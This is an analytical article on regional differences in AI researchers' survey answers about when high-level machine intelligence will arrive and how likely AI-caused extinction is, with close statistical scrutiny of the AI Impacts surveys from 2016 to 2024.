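# Regional and national differences in AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe

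## What the surveys ask and how they assign researchers to regions

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading artificial intelligence (AI) venues. Respondents estimate how soon machines will be able to do everything human workers do, and how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Their answers vary widely, and researchers who studied in Asia answer some of the questions differently from those who studied in North America or Europe.

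*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, grouped respondents by the region where they took their first degree. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of 10% that AI causes human extinction or a comparable loss of human power, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America and 5% for those who had studied in Europe. Oddly, the Asian-educated group was also slightly more hopeful about the overall long-run outcome. Its median probability for an "extremely good" outcome was 15%, against 10% for the North American group, and its median for an "on balance bad" outcome was 10%, against 15%. Both groups gave a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, for which the survey's example was human extinction.

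Asian-educated researchers look more worried on one question and more hopeful on another, and the gap over the worst outcome appears in only one of the two. Before explaining this by culture or politics, it helps to know exactly what the respondents were asked and who counts as "Asian".

### Timelines and catastrophe estimates

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A timeline forecast is a prediction of when AI will reach some level of ability, whatever happens afterwards.

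The AI Impacts surveys define two levels of machine capability. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, the surveys tell respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

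The two definitions describe nearly the same event, but in 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance on full automation of labour only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they note that the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who forecast full automation of labour had no such instruction, and they had first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). A comparison between regions has to use the same milestone for each, because switching milestones moves the date by about 70 years.

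Both of those years are aggregate forecasts, which take a little explaining. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the three pairs, which gives a smooth curve F_i(t): the probability, according to respondent i, that the milestone is feasible within t years. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

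The headline year is the one at which F(t), the average of the respondents' curves, reaches 50%. Some respondents answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. One such answer would make an average of dates too late to be useful, but it only slightly lowers the average probability at each date.

The surveys also randomly assigned each respondent one of two wordings. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those given the fixed-years wording estimated the chance that it would be feasible within a set number of years, which for HLMI was 10, 20 and 40. In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years ahead with fixed probabilities and 34 years ahead with fixed years, although the two wordings should give similar answers. Because the wording was assigned at random,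 it cannot create a regional gap unless people from different regions react to it differently. Still, its 17-year effect was larger than the 11-year gap in HLMI forecasts between Asian-educated respondents and everyone else.

People can expect HLMI sooner than others do without giving a higher estimate of catastrophe. Suppose someone is sure that HLMI will come eventually, thinks it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it comes, and sees no danger from weaker systems. Her catastrophe estimate is 10% whether she expects HLMI in 2040 or in 2140. An earlier date raises her estimate only if she also believes that an early arrival is more dangerous, for example because it leaves less time to prepare.

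Suppose the same person gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 100 years. Her probability of catastrophe in that time is then at most 0.5 × 10% = 5%, although her opinion of the danger hasn't changed. So if a question sets a deadline, two groups that differ only in when they expect HLMI will give different catastrophe estimates.

Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive and estimates of catastrophe have not always moved together from one survey to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, the aggregate forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. (AI Impacts first published the 2022 forecast as 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and small changes to the code later shifted it by a year.) Over the same period, the median catastrophe estimate on the most general wording stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. In the 2024 survey, according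 to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the HLMI forecast moved earlier again, to 2042, and the median catastrophe estimate on that wording doubled to 10%. Because these are changes in whole samples and different people answered each year, they cannot settle whether individuals with short timelines are more worried. They do make it unsafe to infer a regional gap in catastrophe estimates from a regional gap in timelines, or the reverse.

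### Two kinds of question about disaster

The 2023 survey asked about catastrophe in two ways. All respondents divided probability among a range of outcomes from HLMI, and nearly all also answered a direct question about extinction. The direct question had three versions, and each respondent saw only one, so in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods AI Impacts counts four precise questions in all.

All three versions concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". What changes is the cause or the time limit:

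- The general wording names "future AI advances" as the cause. It went to 1,321 people, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.
- The loss-of-control wording names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". It went to 661 people, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.
- The 100-year wording repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years". It went to 655 people, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

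Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity (deliberate misuse is another), so the loss-of-control estimate should be no higher than the general one, yet it is higher. The same thing happened in 2022, with far fewer respondents, when the medians were again 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general question. No respondent saw more than one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The most likely explanation is that a specific story about how the disaster happens makes it seem more probable, a familiar effect in the psychology of judgement. The mean for the 100-year wording is lower than for the general wording, as it should be.

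The regional medians of 10% and 5% differ by as much as the medians for two versions of the question. Grace and colleagues do not state which version the regional figures come from, or whether they combine all three. If they pooled the versions, random assignment should have given each region roughly the same mixture, and the wording would not explain the gap. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move a median directly from 5% to 10%. The preprint gives no margin of error for the regional medians.

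In the other, conditional kind of question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and consider "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They divide 100% among five outcomes: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The first survey, in 2016, included this question, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from best to worst.

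In 2023, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI a mean probability of 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. The share giving a probability of at least 10% was also lower, at 38% compared with 47%. The wording should produce the opposite result, because the "extremely bad" question assumes that HLMI arrives, which the direct questions do not, and includes disasters short of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who thinks weaker AI is unlikely to wipe people out should therefore give "extremely bad" at least as high a probability as they give on the general extinction question.

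The question format may explain the difference between the two numbers. When people must divide 100% among five outcomes, raising the probability of one means lowering another, but a single question about extinction has no such constraint. This is a conjecture, but it suggests that neither number precisely measures what a researcher believes, and that a regional gap found in only one format could be due as much to the format as to the region.

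The Asian-educated group's hopefulness can be consistent with its answers on extinction. A person can put 10% on extinction and 60% on good outcomes, and many researchers hold similar views. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them put at least 5% on the extremely bad outcome. Nearly two thirds of the whole sample gave some probability to both the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. It remains puzzling that the Asian-educated group stands out on the extinction question but not in the "extremely bad" category.

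Each of the five medians is the middle answer for one box taken separately, so together they do not describe a typical respondent and need not add up to 100%. They add up to 80% for the Asian-educated group and 75% for the North American group. Adding the two "good" medians therefore does not give a valid measure of a group's total optimism.

### Who counts as being from where

A survey can assign a researcher to a region in at least three ways: by where she took her first degree, by where she works now, or by nationality. AI researchers move between countries unusually often, so the three methods can place the same person in three different regions. A researcher with an Indian passport who took her bachelor's degree in Toronto and now works at a laboratory in Zurich would be Asian by nationality, North American by undergraduate study, and European by workplace.

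The AI Impacts surveys assign researchers to regions by where they did their undergraduate study, so the catastrophe estimate of someone who studied in North America and now works elsewhere goes into the North American median. The opposite case is probably more common. Someone who graduated in Beijing, moved to California for a doctorate and has worked there for fifteen years counts as Asian in these results. The "Asian" median therefore does not measure opinion at laboratories in Asia, and the 10% figure does not measure what AI researchers think in China or any other single country.

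Where a researcher studied as an undergraduate is fixed by the time they start publishing, whereas their workplace can change. For most people it is also a reasonable proxy for where they grew up, so it is suitable for testing explanations based on upbringing, first language or early schooling. It is a poor measure for explanations based on current surroundings, such as what colleagues talk about, what an employer rewards or how a government speaks about AI risk, and the current workplace is better for those. Nationality falls somewhere in between, and it can change without any change in a person's views.

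The categories are also coarse. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues group the 2023 HLMI forecasts by where respondents earned their first degrees: 624 in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. A single Asian group combines graduates of Indian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean universities, so its average would hide any difference between those countries. For the five-outcome question, the preprint uses only three groups: Asia, North America and all other locations, including Europe.

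A single study can assign regions in more than one way. Grace and colleagues checked whether certain kinds of people avoided the 2023 survey by comparing respondents with non-respondents, guessing each person's region from public data. They refer to people "in Asia" in this check, whereas they group the forecasts by where people studied. A Beijing graduate in California could therefore count as Asian in the forecasts and North American in the response rate.

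### The four AI Impacts surveys

The surveys share most of their questions but differ considerably in size. The first two went to authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023, invitations also went to authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR).

| Survey | In the field | Venues | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
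| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | – | 352 | – |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 (18,459 delivered) | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

The number of invitations for 2022 is calculated from the number of respondents and the response rate. That survey went to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because another survey was using the other half of the addresses. In 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone whose address they could find. They also offered $50 for taking part, after people offered payment in a pilot responded at a substantially higher rate. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk.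 Including more venues in 2023 seems to have had little effect on comparisons between years, since that year's respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The field date, invitations and response rate in the table come from Portfolio's report on the survey. The number of responses fell from 2,052 to 1,580 after people invited by mistake were removed, so the analysis includes researchers from about 8% of the addresses. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with its own count of 2,778 respondents for 2023.

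Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so each question has fewer answers than the survey has respondents. In 2022, 149 people answered the general extinction question. Dividing them among three or four regions leaves a few dozen answers in each, too few to tell a median of 5% from one of 10% with any confidence. The 2023 survey, with 1,321 answers to the same question, is the first of the four with enough answers to give a regional comparison of catastrophe estimates much statistical weight.

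## Timeline forecasts by region in the surveys of conference authors

Regional data on timelines go back further than regional data on catastrophe estimates, starting with the 2016 survey. In that survey, the aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 30 years (2046) among respondents educated in Asia and 74 years (2090) among those educated in North America. The forecast for the whole sample was 45 years.

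*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that survey, also compares the two countries where the most respondents had studied as undergraduates. The forecast was 28 years for those who had studied in China and 76 for those who had studied in the United States. The paper calls these figures medians, but they are aggregate forecasts, like the regional figures. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, describes such an aggregate as "basically a mean".

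A gap of 44 years is large compared with other differences between groups of experts. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put almost the same question to a broader set of researchers. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, and the nearest equivalent in the 2016 AI Impacts survey was 2057. Roboticists and machine learning researchers therefore differed by about eight years, less than a fifth of the gap between people who published at the same two conferences but studied on different continents.

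### How many people the 2016 figures represent

The survey had 352 respondents, but the regional comparison of HLMI forecasts covers only 211 of them: 68 who had studied in Asia, 64 in North America, 58 in Europe and 21 elsewhere. The Chinese figure comes from 36 people and the American one from 53. Each respondent saw one of the two question wordings, so about 18 Chinese-educated respondents answered each wording if the split was even.

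The country comparison mostly repeats the regional one. China supplied 36 of the 68 Asian-educated respondents, and the United States supplied 53 of the 64 North American ones, so the country figures of 28 and 76 years do not independently confirm the regional figures of 30 and 74. Early forecasts in 2016 were apparently not limited to graduates of Chinese universities. Treating the Asian figure as a weighted average, which is only approximately right, gives roughly 32 years for the other 32 people in that group, 20 of whom had studied in India.

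Groups this small give imprecise dates, especially because respondents disagree so much that the average probability rises slowly from one year to the next. As an illustration, suppose the average rises by half a percentage point a year around the 50% mark, and individual answers for a given year have a standard deviation of 35 points. With 68 people, the standard error of the average is 35/√68, or about 4 points, and an error of 4 points moves the date when the average reaches 50% by about eight years. Errors of that size in both groups would not remove a 44-year gap, but they make its exact size uncertain.

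### The 2016 regression

Regional differences in forecasts might actually be due to differences in respondents' seniority, standing or gender. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* uses individual forecasts to check this with a robust regression, which gives outlying answers less weight than an ordinary regression would. The outcome is the natural logarithm of the number of years until HLMI, using the year at which each person's own curve reaches 50%. The predictors are region of undergraduate study, question wording, gender, the logarithm of citation count, and seniority, measured as years since starting a doctorate.

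Asia has no row of its own in the results, so it is the baseline for the other regions:

log(years) = a + 1.05 × N + 0.52 × E + (terms for the remaining predictors)

Here N is 1 for someone who studied in North America and 0 otherwise, and E does the same for Europe. Because the outcome is a logarithm, adding 1.05 to it multiplies the number of years by e^1.05, which is about 2.9. The standard error of 0.21 gives a 95% interval of 1.05 ± 1.96 × 0.21 for the coefficient, or 1.9 to 4.3 for the multiplier. The same arithmetic works for each region:

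| Region of undergraduate study | Coefficient | Standard error | Multiplier relative to Asia | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.05 | 0.21 | 2.9 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Europe | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Middle East | −0.23 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Other | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.4 |

If a researcher educated in Asia would forecast 30 years, a similar researcher educated in Europe would forecast about 50, and one educated in North America about 86.

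The multipliers above assume that the region variables stayed as zeros and ones. The paper describes its inputs as standardised, which usually means dividing each one by its standard deviation, but does not specify whether this included the region variables. If the North American variable had been on a scale of standard deviations, the full step from Asia to North America would multiply the forecast by almost ten. That is much larger than the gap between the aggregate forecasts, where 74 is only about 2.5 times 30, so the assumption is probably right.

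Citation count, seniority and gender do not explain the gap. Their coefficients were small and could easily be due to chance, with p-values between 0.45 and 0.55. The North American coefficient was about three times the size of the one for question wording, and its p-value of less than 0.00001 is significant by almost any standard. The European result is less secure. Its p-value is 0.016, and it is one of eight coefficients in the same table, so it would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

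A few people who think HLMI is centuries away can push a group's aggregate forecast back a long way. If a fifth of a group gives HLMI practically no chance within the period, the other four fifths have to average 62.5% before the whole group reaches 50%. A minority of extreme sceptics could in principle explain the North American forecast of 74 years. But they are unlikely to account for the regression's multiplier of 2.9, because the regression uses each person's own forecast, compresses long horizons by taking logarithms, and gives less weight to outliers.

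People usually describe the result as Asian-educated researchers expecting HLMI unusually early, but the estimates fit about as well with North Americans, and to a lesser extent Europeans, expecting it unusually late. Respondents from the Middle East and the remaining regions gave forecasts close to the Asian ones or slightly earlier. However, the regional comparison included only 21 of these respondents, and the wide intervals in the table are consistent with forecasts much earlier or later than the Asian ones.

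The regression has no predictor for research area, employer or the country where a respondent now works. If people who studied in Asia were more likely to work on a fast-moving branch of machine learning, the region coefficients would include the effect of that work.

### Where the gap lies in the occupation forecasts

A smaller part of the 2016 sample forecast when four jobs could be automated, and then answered the question about full automation of labour. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives those results by region, and the size of the gap between North America and Asia depends heavily on the milestone. The figures below are years from 2016 to a 50% chance that automation is feasible. The last two columns compare North America with Asia, in years and as a ratio.

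| Occupation | Asia | Europe | North America | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

The Asian and North American groups give almost the same forecast for truck drivers. Their forecasts differ by about ten years for surgeons and retail salespeople, and by 64 years for the automation of every occupation. The gap is wider for more distant forecasts partly because the same proportional disagreement produces more years of difference over a longer horizon.

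The pattern is less clear in the ratios. The largest proportional gap is for retail salespeople, whom the Asian group expected machines to replace within 10 years and the North American group within 20. Both groups expected machines to replace truck drivers within 10 years. Since the regions agreed on only one of these near-term forecasts about ordinary jobs, how far off a forecast is can't alone explain why they disagree.

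European respondents expected truck drivers and surgeons to be automated later than the Asian and North American groups did, but they gave the earliest forecast for AI researchers, at 80 years, compared with 109 for the Asian group and 124 for the North American group. If Asian-educated respondents simply expected all AI progress to be faster, they should have given the earliest forecast for AI researchers too.

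The Asian forecasts are inconsistent, which is a reason for caution about these reversals. In the Asian column, AI researchers become automatable after 109 years and all occupations after 104, which is impossible because "all occupations" includes AI researchers. If every respondent had answered both questions consistently, the averaged curves could not have crossed in this way. Either some people gave inconsistent answers, or fitting curves to three points per person distorted the results, or slightly different groups of people answered the two questions.

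Grace and colleagues count only 97 answers about full automation in the 2016 survey, across all regions. If the regions had the same shares as in the HLMI question, about 31 came from Asia, 29 from North America and 27 from Europe. The occupation table has no margins of error, and with groups this small, the 29-year difference between European and Asian forecasts for automating AI researchers' work could well be chance. Even the 64-year gap for all occupations is only a rough figure.

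The gap between the Asian and North American forecasts is larger in years for full automation than for HLMI (64 versus 44), but smaller as a ratio (about 1.6 versus 2.5).

### Later surveys

In 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar population and published the results in *Forecasting AI progress* (2022). They invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. On the long-run effects of HLMI, the median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 2% to an extremely bad one. Grace and colleagues' summary of the survey includes no timelines by region, so 2019 is missing from the comparison over time.

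The same journal article states that respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI "significantly sooner" than those with one from North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Because the difference appeared in three separate samples, it is unlikely to be an accident of who answered in 2016. But a significant difference can be of any size, so this statement does not show whether the 2022 gap was closer to 40 years or to 10.

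In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report an 11-year gap between the forecasts of Asian-educated respondents and those of everyone else. This is much better evidence than the 2016 figures, because the Asian group alone is about nine times as large. As in 2016, time in the field made no significant difference to the forecast, and neither did citation count.

The preprint plots a separate curve for each region but gives a difference in years only between Asia and everyone else. It has no regional breakdown for the four occupations or for full automation, so it is unknown whether the odd pattern in the 2016 occupation table, with no gap for truck drivers and a large one for sales staff, would hold in a larger sample.

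### Did the gap shrink from 44 years to 11?

A direct comparison of the two results, which suggests that the regional gap shrank by three quarters in seven years, is misleading for two reasons.

First, the comparison group changed. The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America, the region with the latest forecast. The 11-year gap in 2023 was between Asia and everyone else, and Europeans were the largest part of that group. Judging by the 2016 regression, European forecasts fell between those of Asia and North America, so including Europeans makes the gap smaller even if nobody has changed their mind.

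A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In 2016, 68 of the 211 people in the regional comparison, or 32%, had studied in Asia. If the whole-sample forecast of 45 years is approximately a weighted average of the Asian forecast and the forecast T of everyone else, then

45 ≈ 0.32 × 30 + 0.68 × T

which makes T about 52 years. On the definition used in 2023, the 2016 gap was therefore around 22 years.

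The second reason is that the whole sample's forecast for HLMI fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023. A group can't be 44 years ahead of another when the typical forecast is 24 years. If all respondents had halved their forecasts, the gap in years would also have halved, but the proportional difference between regions would have stayed the same.

Applying the same weighted average to 2023, when 39% of respondents with a known region had studied in Asia, gives estimates for both groups in both years:

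| Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 45 | 24 |
| Asian-educated | 30 | about 17 (estimate) |
| Everyone else | about 52 (estimate) | about 28 (estimate) |
| Gap | about 22 (estimate) | 11 |
| Ratio | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |

Compared in this way, the gap in years halved, but the ratio hardly changed. The estimates are crude because the 50% points of averaged curves do not combine exactly like ordinary averages. The Asian group's curve was probably steeper around its 50% point because its horizon was shorter, and allowing for this moves everyone else's 2016 forecast to about 59 years. The 2016 gap would then be 29 years and the ratio about 2.0, while the 2023 column would change little. The forecasts may therefore have converged somewhat between 2016 and 2023, but by far less than the fall from 44 to 11 years.

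The 2023 survey also invited authors from more venues, and many new people entered AI research between 2016 and 2023, so the "Asian-educated" respondents of 2023 are a different group from those of 2016 and may come from a different mix of countries. The 2016 regression adjusted for seniority, citations and question wording, while the 11 years is an unadjusted difference between groups.

The gap between Asia and North America alone could have been larger than 11 years in 2023, and it was if European forecasts still fell between the two. A direct comparison with the 2016 headline result would require a separate curve for North America, with a date and an interval.

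Changes in the regional mix of respondents explain very little of the overall shift toward earlier forecasts. The Asian-educated share rose from 32% to 39%. Moving 7% of the sample from a group with a later forecast to one whose forecast is 22 to 29 years earlier brings the average forward by about two years at most, compared with an actual shift of 21 years.

### The 2024 survey

Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey again gave shorter timelines. According to Portfolio, they put a 50% chance on HLMI within 18 years, and the date for full automation of labour moved to 2098, still 56 years after the date for HLMI. Neither Portfolio's report nor AI Impacts' summary page breaks these forecasts down by region. If the regional gap had shrunk in proportion to the HLMI timeline, it would have fallen from 11 years in 2023 to about 8, but this is an extrapolation, and the regional forecasts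 could have moved further apart instead.

The newest forecasts date from December 2024, before the progress AI made in 2025 and 2026. Such forecasts can change quickly, as they did between 2022 and 2023. If researchers from different regions have reacted differently to the progress since 2024, the gap between them could now be wider or narrower than any of the surveys found.

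## Extinction estimates by region in the surveys of conference authors

The higher extinction estimate among Asian-educated researchers comes only from the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues report it in one sentence of an appendix. They give a median of 10% for Asia and 5% each for North America and Europe, and add that region "affected responses somewhat".

The paper does not report how many people each median is based on, which of the three wordings the medians cover, or any significance test. Some of this can be worked out, at least roughly, from other numbers in the paper.

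### The medians side by side

The table below shows the regional medians for the extinction question and for the five outcomes of HLMI. It also includes two other ways of dividing the same respondents. All figures are percentages. For the five outcomes, the row for everyone educated outside Asia and North America includes Europeans.

| Group | Extinction question | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
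|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated in Asia | 10 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Educated in North America | 5 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Educated in Europe | 5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Educated outside Asia and North America | – | 10 | 25 | 20 | 17.5 | 5 |
| Works in industry | 5 | 12.75 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Works in academia | 5 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Has thought more about the subject | 9 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
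| Has thought less about the subject | 5 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 5 |

The Asian-educated group has the highest median on extinction and the lowest on "on balance bad". It shares the highest median for "extremely good" with people who have thought more about the subject. Those people also have a higher median on extinction than people who have thought less (9% against 5%), although the two groups have the same median of 5% for "extremely bad". The Asian-educated group shows the same pattern of a gap on one question and none on the other, so an explanation that applies only to that group is probably wrong.

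The employer rows help narrow down which wording the medians come from. On the loss-of-control wording, 51% of all respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If the medians came only from those answers, industry and academia could hardly both have a median of 5%, since that would mean at most half of each group gave 10% or more. That leaves the general wording, the 100-year wording, or a combination of all three. A combination seems most likely, because the medians appear in the appendix under the heading the main text uses for all the extinction questions.

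### How two people in a hundred can double a median

Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can take very few values. For example, two groups of 100 researchers might have no answers between 5% and 10%, with the people near the middle answering exactly 5% or exactly 10%. If 51 people in the first group answer 5% or less and 49 answer 10% or more, its median is 5%. If 49 people in the second group answer 5% or less and 51 answer 10% or more, its median is 10%. The second group looks twice as worried, although the groups differ by only two people. Changing those two people's answers from 5% to 10% raises the group's mean by 2 × 5 / 100, or 0.1 percentage points.

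The 2023 survey was close to this tipping point. On the general wording, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control wording the share was only four points higher, at 51%, and the median was 10%. Yet between the 100-year wording, at 41%, and the general wording, at 47%, there is a larger difference of six points, and both have a median of 5%. (One passage in the paper describes these as the shares giving "greater than" 10%. They must be the shares giving 10% or more, as other passages have it, because a median of exactly 10% is impossible if 51% of people answered above it.)

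A median of 5% in one region and 10% in another therefore shows that at least half of the respondents in only one region answered 10% or more, but not how far apart the two groups are. Equal medians can also hide a fairly large difference. If 35% of European-educated respondents and 49% of North American-educated ones had answered 10% or more, both medians could still be 5%.

### How big the regional gap could be

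Although the medians cannot give the size of the gap, they do set a minimum. A median of 10% means that at least half of the Asian-educated respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If 39% of the people who answered about extinction had studied in Asia, as on the HLMI question, and if the few people with no known region gave similar answers to the rest, then on the general wording

0.39 × A + 0.61 × E = 47%

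where A is the share of the Asian-educated group giving at least 10%, and E is the share of everyone else. If A is 50%, the lowest value its median allows, E is about 45%, and the gap is five points. If A is 60%, E is about 39%, and the gap is 21 points. The published medians fit both cases.

The same calculation works for the 100-year wording and for the three wordings combined. The table's last column gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two shares, 1.96 × √(0.25/n_A + 0.25/n_E), where n_A and n_E are the estimated numbers of people in the two groups.

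| Wording behind the medians | Answers | Asian-educated (estimate) | Whole-sample share giving at least 10% | Smallest gap the medians allow | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 480 | 47% | 5 points | ±6 points |
| 100-year | 655 | 240 | 41% | 15 points | ±8 points |
| All three combined | 2,637 | 960 | 46.5% | 6 points | ±4 points |

If Grace and colleagues combined the wordings, even the smallest possible gap is larger than the margin of error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If they used the general wording alone, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Region was also one of several characteristics they compared, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance.

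Asian-educated respondents probably did really differ from the rest in 2023. But the difference may have been no more than six people in every hundred choosing 10% or more where others would have chosen 5% or less, which is a much weaker result than "twice the risk of extinction".

### More hopeful, but with a higher extinction estimate

A group can be more hopeful on average and still see a greater risk of extinction if it gives less probability to the outcomes in between. Suppose one researcher divides her 100% among the five outcomes, from best to worst, as 25, 30, 20, 10 and 15. Another divides it as 10, 35, 25, 20 and 10. To compare them, score the outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. (Grace and colleagues use a weighted sum of this general kind to rank respondents by optimism in one of their charts.) The average scores are:

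- first researcher: 0.25 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 − 0.10 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.40
- second researcher: 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 − 0.20 × 1 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.15

The first researcher is more optimistic overall, although she gives the worst outcome a 15% chance and the second gives it only 10%. The first thinks advanced AI will probably go well, but that if it goes badly, it may go very badly.

The Asian-educated group's medians partly fit this pattern. They are lower than the North American group's for "on balance bad" and higher for both good outcomes. But people with such polarised views should also give "extremely bad" a higher probability, and the two groups' medians for that outcome are the same.

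The tipping point may be all that is needed to explain this. On the general extinction question, 47% of the whole sample gave at least 10%, so a group only three points above average reaches a median of 10%. On the five-outcome question, only 38% gave "extremely bad" at least 10%, and a group would have to be 12 points above average before its median got there. Now suppose that the Asian-educated share is six points higher than everyone else's on both questions:

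| Question | Asian-educated giving at least 10% | Everyone else giving at least 10% | Resulting medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction question | 51% | 45% | 10% and 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 42% | 36% | 5% and 5% |

The shares in this table are hypothetical, but they reproduce the published medians exactly. The same small difference between regions makes one region's median double the other's on one question but leaves the medians equal on the other question. It would also explain the median of 9% among people who have thought more about the subject, which suggests that close to half of them gave the higher answers.

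Answers to the two questions might also conflict because respondents interpreted the questions differently. The extinction question includes "severe disempowerment". A respondent who expects machines to take permanent control of human affairs while people live comfortably could count that as disempowerment on one question and as a good outcome on the other, although the word "severe" makes this a strained reading. If this view were more common among people educated in Asia, they would look both more worried and more hopeful. No published result tests this, and reading the question in a second language could have a similar effect.

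The Asian-educated group's earlier HLMI forecasts are a poor explanation for the difference in extinction estimates, because expecting HLMI 11 years sooner would add little probability, even when the question sets a 100-year deadline.

The evidence that Asian-educated respondents are more hopeful is rather weak. The groups are large, with roughly 980 people educated in Asia and 650 in North America, but the differences are again single steps between round numbers. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic characteristics had no significant association with answers about HLMI's arrival or its overall outcome. They describe two exceptions. Forecasts of HLMI's arrival differed by region, and women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They do not list region as an exception for the outcome question, which suggests that the difference in hopefulness was not statistically significant.

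Employment could also explain some of the Asian-educated respondents' optimism if they were more likely to work in industry, where median estimates for both good outcomes were somewhat higher than in academia. The same explanation doesn't work for extinction, because the median was 5% in both groups.

### What better statistics would show

The share of each group whose estimate is at least 10% would be much more useful than the median, because it changes gradually as opinion changes. It would need a confidence interval, so readers could tell a real gap from noise, and ideally the shares above other thresholds, such as 1% and 25%, would be reported too.

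Regional means would add information that the share giving at least 10% cannot. If six people in a group of 100 gave 10% instead of 5%, the mean would rise by 0.3 points. If they gave 50% instead of 5%, it would rise by 2.7 points. The share giving at least 10% is the same in both cases, but in the second the group contains a minority who are seriously alarmed. However, a few very high answers can dominate a mean. In 2023 the mean on the general wording was more than three times the median.

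Grace and colleagues publish shares by seniority but not by region. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The share was 56.3% among people with over 10,000 citations and 48.0% among those with at least 20 years in their field. The paper concludes that seniority made little difference, but the published shares let readers see the ten-point drop for the longest-serving researchers and judge for themselves.

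An inconsistency in the same appendix is another reason to recalculate the regional figures from the raw answers. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%. In the next table, the median for people who had thought more is 5%, so at least half of them gave 5% or less. If both tables define the group in the same way, they cannot both be right. The regional medians may still be right, but they come from the same set of comparisons, and the paper has no second statistic to check them against.

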